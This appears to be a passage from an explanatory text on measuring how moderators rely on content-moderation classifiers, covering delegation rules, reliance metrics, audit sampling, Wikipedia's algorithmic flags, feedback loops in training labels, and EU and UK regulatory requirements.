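Suppose a forum gets 10,000 posts a day and its classifier flags 500 of them. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the flagged posts takes nearly three hours. If delegation rules could safely handle 300 of them, reviewing the rest would take just over an hour a day. Writing the rules also takes time. The crowdworkers wrote their ten or so in about ten minutes, but a careful team would need longer to test each one.

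Rules are also faster for users. The classifier can remove a threat as soon as someone posts it, whereas a flagged post stays up, or stays hidden, until a moderator is free. But under a rule, the classifier acts on posts that no one has read, following a decision made before they were written.

When language changes, both the classifier and delegation rules can fail. If the classifier confidently misses the new drug emoji, it flags nothing. A moderator who recognises the emoji can write a rule within minutes, but a delegation rule will not help because it acts only when the classifier also predicts a violation. The moderator needs a plain rule that sends every post containing the emoji for review.

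The opposite problem arises when harmless posts start to resemble violations. In the earlier blizzard example, the classifier gave 200 posts about snow the same high score, and 120 of them were harmless. A delegation rule for "snow" would remove all 200. A moderator reviewing them one by one would probably realize after a few that people were posting about the weather. Limiting how many posts each rule can act on would reduce wrongful removals. If the rule normally matches 100 posts a week, the system could stop acting alone after 120 in a week and ask a moderator about the next one.

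## Checking whether the signals help in daily use

A display or rule that worked in an experiment may fail with another team's posts and workload, so a platform has to test it on its own moderators. The override rate, the share of the classifier's labels that moderators reverse, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is weak evidence of whether moderators are making better decisions.

The override rate, the share of labels that moderators reverse, doesn't show whether their decisions are correct. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 posts. A moderator who reverses those 10 labels ends up with no errors, while one who reverses 10 correct labels ends up with 20, yet both have an override rate of 10%. If the rate falls after the platform adds confidence scores, moderators may have stopped reversing correct labels, or they may have stopped reading the posts. The rate would also fall if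 the classifier improved.

Surveys are a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.425) between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Two measures of reliance

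Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures. Both require a person to decide a case for which the researchers know the right answer, see the AI's advice, and then decide again.

- **Correct reliance on AI** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where their first decision was wrong and the advice was right.
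- **Correct self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where their first decision was right and the advice was wrong.

Here are ten invented decisions by one moderator.

| Post | Right answer | First decision | Classifier | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| 2 | Remove | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Remove | Keep | Keep |
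| 4 | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| 5 | Keep | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| 6 | Remove | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| 7 | Remove | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| 8 | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| 9 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 10 | Keep | Remove | Remove | Remove |

On posts 1 to 3, the moderator was wrong at first and the classifier was right. The moderator switched to the classifier's answer on two of them, so correct reliance on AI is 2/3, or 67%. On posts 4 to 7, the moderator was right at first and the classifier was wrong. The moderator kept the original answer on three of them, so correct self-reliance is 3/4, or 75%. Posts 8 to 10 don't count towards either measure, because the moderator and the classifier agreed from the start and nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

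The moderator made seven correct decisions after seeing the classifier's advice, compared with six before seeing it and five for the classifier alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the combined result is better than both the person's and the classifier's results alone, as it is here.

A platform needs both measures, because a moderator who accepts every label scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. One measure can also improve while the other gets worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led people to rely correctly on AI more often than explanations based only on features of the case did, but to rely correctly on themselves less often than when they had no explanation.

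Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 crowdworkers to identify fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised correct reliance on it from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant result. Correct self-reliance hardly changed, at 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them. People who saw the highlights were right 56.3% of the time after the advice, not significantly more often than before it.

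Asking moderators for two decisions takes time and may change how they use advice, so a platform would normally do it only on a sample. These measures also miss mistakes that the moderator and the classifier share, such as when neither recognises a new drug emoji.

### Test posts with known answers

A team can carefully review a set of posts in advance, so that it knows the right answers, and mix them into the ordinary queue. The set needs to include extra classifier errors, because if the classifier is right on 98% of posts, a moderator who judges 400 posts a day sees only about eight wrong labels. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right 86% of the time.

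Overall accuracy on such a set can be misleading. In this invented example, a new display helps moderators catch the classifier's errors but also makes them reverse a few more of its correct labels.

| Moderators' accuracy | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier is right | 96% | 93% |
| When the classifier is wrong | 40% | 60% |
| On a test set with half the labels wrong | 68.0% | 76.5% |
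| In a live queue with 5% of labels wrong | 93.2% | 91.4% |

The new display looks much better in the test but would make live decisions worse. Like cognitive forcing, it is worth using only on doubtful posts, which here means posts where the classifier is wrong more than about 13% of the time. The team should also keep test posts few and far apart, because moderators who often see the classifier make errors may learn to distrust it more than they should.

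### Auditing posts without a flag

Test posts show how moderators respond to a signal, but not how many errors the signal misses in live traffic. Someone has to check a random sample of unflagged posts to estimate that number.

In the earlier example of a classifier with a 2% error rate, a low-confidence flag marked 11,400 of 100,000 posts, including 1,600 with wrong labels. If an auditor checks 1,000 of the other 88,600 posts and finds five wrong labels, the platform can estimate that the flag missed about 440 errors and caught 78% of the total. Because this estimate is based on only five errors, the flag could plausibly have missed anywhere from 140 to 1,030 errors and caught between 61% and 92%.

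A simple random sample will contain few posts in less common languages. The auditor can check extra posts in those languages, then weight each language's result by its share of traffic.

Appeals provide some of this information without an audit. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number and success rate of appeals to look for signs that Meta was removing too many harmless posts. But many users never appeal, and these figures don't cover violations that stayed online.

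### Comparing moderators with and without the display

In a before-and-after comparison, gains from practice can look like a benefit of the display, as the fact-checkers' improvement between rounds showed. It is better to randomly assign moderators to work with or without the display during the same weeks. The people who check their decisions should not know which moderators saw the display.

Detecting small improvements requires many checked decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92%, the platform needs about 3,200 checked posts in each group. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% requires only about 200. These figures assume that the decisions are independent, so a comparison with only a few moderators in each group needs more checked posts.

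The platform should also record time per case, separately for flagged and unflagged posts. Suppose moderators used to spend 20 seconds on every post, and now spend 47 seconds on the 10% with a flag and 17 seconds on the rest. The flag has shifted their attention to the doubtful posts, but the average is still 20 seconds. The platform should look at time alongside accuracy, because a moderator may decide faster after finding the relevant fact or after giving up on a hard case.

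### What Wikipedia's flags did

A platform that already flags posts above a fixed score can learn whether the flag affects removals without running a new experiment. Posts just below and just above the threshold are about equally likely to break a rule, but only those above it get a flag. A sudden jump in removals at the threshold is therefore probably an effect of the flag.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) used this method on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's graded flags, described earlier, warn volunteers about damage, not the classifier's uncertainty. Volunteers could also see whether an editor had an account and a user page.

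On English Wikipedia, the flags raised the chance that someone would revert (undo) an edit from about 6% to 17% at the "maybe damaging" threshold and from about 25% to 47% at the "likely damaging" threshold. The effect differed between groups of editors.

| Flag | Editors | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
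| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, volunteers reverted unregistered editors' work far more often than registered editors' work with similar scores. The "likely damaging" flag narrowed that gap from 18 percentage points to about 6, mainly because volunteers reverted many more edits by registered editors. But the "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between registered editors without a user page, who are often new, and those with one.

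Equal revert rates would not prove that the system was fair either. The classifier overstated the risk of damage more for unregistered editors, so their edits were probably damaging less often than registered editors' edits with the same score.

To look for mistaken reverts, the researchers counted those that a third editor later undid. Among reverts of unregistered editors' work, the share undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold. TeBlunthuis and colleagues take this as evidence of fewer false positives, but volunteers also reverted many more edits. Together, these results imply that the share of all these edits that volunteers reverted and a third editor then restored rose from about 1.0% to 1.4%. The measure also misses mistakes that no one noticed, and the third editor may have seen the flag too.

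### When decisions become training labels

These results also show that using moderators' decisions as training labels is dangerous, because the classifier would learn partly from its own flags. If Wikipedia had treated every revert as proof of damage, edits just above the "maybe damaging" threshold would have been labeled damaging three times as often as nearly identical edits just below it.

The same thing distorts measured accuracy. Consider a classifier that is wrong on 100 of 1,000 posts. Moderators who see its labels correct 40 of the errors, accept the other 60 and keep the 900 correct labels. If the platform scores the classifier against their decisions, its accuracy appears to be 96% instead of the true 90%. The more moderators over-rely on the classifier, the more accurate it looks. If the platform then retrains the classifier on those decisions, it learns to repeat the 60 accepted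 errors, perhaps with higher confidence and so without a low-confidence flag.

Blind double review breaks this loop. Two moderators independently judge a random sample of posts without seeing the classifier's label, its score or each other's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. Using one blind reviewer would also remove the classifier's influence, but that reviewer's mistakes would affect the results. If the reviewer is right on 95% of posts and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, a classifier that is 90% accurate will agree with them on only 86% of posts.

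Two such reviewers agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of posts, and when they agree, they are right 99.7% of the time. The platform can estimate the reviewers' accuracy from how often they disagree, using the earlier formula for annotators who contradict themselves. A disagreement rate of 9.5% implies that each reviewer has an error rate of 5%.

The formula assumes that the reviewers are equally accurate and make independent errors, so it overestimates their accuracy if both tend to miss the same slang. A sample of 500 posts takes 1,000 reviews and about 48 tie-breaks. The platform should leave this sample out of the training data to keep it usable as a test.

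As a similar precaution, volunteers who labelled edits to train Wikipedia's classifier used a screen that hid who had made each edit. But the training data also included edits by established editors that the developers assumed were harmless, which may have made the classifier too likely to rate such editors' work as harmless.

### Scoring decisions when moderators disagree

Blind reviewers will still disagree about the bombing survivor's bitter joke. The platform can score each decision by the share of blind reviewers who made the same choice, rather than count the minority's choice as an error. If six of ten reviewers would remove the joke, removing it scores 0.6 and keeping it scores 0.4.

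For a threat that 19 of 20 reviewers would remove, removing it scores 0.95 and keeping it scores 0.05, so a mistake on a clear case lowers a moderator's score much more than a mistake on a divided one. The platform can check whether a display raises moderators' average score. It should not expect scores near 1 on divided posts, since even the majority's choice on the joke scores only 0.6.

The two reliance measures need a right answer, so the platform should calculate them only on posts where blind reviewers nearly all agree. On other posts, it can check whether moderators asked a colleague or reported an unclear rule.

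An average over all reviewers can still hide a small group's view. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (*Are you sure?*, 2025) looked for this kind of bias in 11 hate speech models, using two datasets that recorded annotators' gender and ethnicity. They used the Brier score to measure how far a model's probabilities were from each annotator's label, then subtracted the model's score against the majority label. For example, if a model gives a message a 0.80 chance of being hateful and the majority labels it hateful, the model's score against the majority label is 0.04. Its score against an annotator who disagrees is 0.64, so the difference is 0.60.

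The researchers compared the pattern of these differences in four groups of annotators with the pattern for all annotators. They concluded that most models were least uncertain about men's labels and most uncertain about non-white people's, and that the models' F1 scores did not show this.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In CREHate, one of the datasets, non-white men were the group closest to the overall pattern for ten of the 11 models. The difference is zero whenever an annotator agrees with the majority, and only 4.9% of labels in one dataset and 9.7% in the other disagreed with it. A group's result therefore depends heavily on how often its members disagreed with the majority, which is the same for every model. For non-white women in CREHate, ten of the 11 models had almost identical results.

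A platform could run a simpler check on its own classifier by measuring how often each group of reviewers rejects labels that the classifier assigned with at least 90% confidence. If one group rejects these labels much more often than the others, the low-confidence flag is missing posts that matter to that group.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish figures on their moderation. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Services must also report how many complaints they received and decisions they reversed. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the first reports in a common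 format were due in February. The largest platforms must report twice a year and other services at least once.

The Digital Services Act does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, note that the Act also does not specify which posts to test or whose judgments to treat as correct. They argue for measuring precision and recall (the share of violations that a system finds) instead of overall accuracy, which is misleading when violations are rare.

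Article 20 requires online platforms to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints about moderation, and platforms may not leave these decisions to automation alone. This duty applies after a complaint, so it does not require a person to review every post before the platform removes it.

Ofcom, the UK regulator that writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023, published its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* in May 2026. The guidance covers hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known images, and sets no fixed percentage for human review. Under the guidance, services should review more matches when the technology is less reliable, and consider both the harm that delay could do to the person pictured and the effect of a mistake on the user who posted the image. The guidance also describes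 rechecking samples of automated and human decisions, and using methods such as user reports and stratified sampling to find images the system missed.

More British rules are pending. In November, Murray (2026) presented Parliament with changes to four codes and a new code on technology that searches for illegal content (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they were not in force in early December. In May, Ofcom advised the government on minimum accuracy standards for tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse material. The Secretary of State must approve these standards before they can apply.

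The EU reporting duty and Ofcom's guidance on human review do not require a platform to show moderators how reliable the label on a particular post is. A published average error rate does not give them that information. The classifier in the earlier example is wrong on 1% of spam and 40% of satire. If one post in 39 were satire and the rest spam, its published error rate would be 2%, but a moderator judging a satirical post needs to know the 40% rate.
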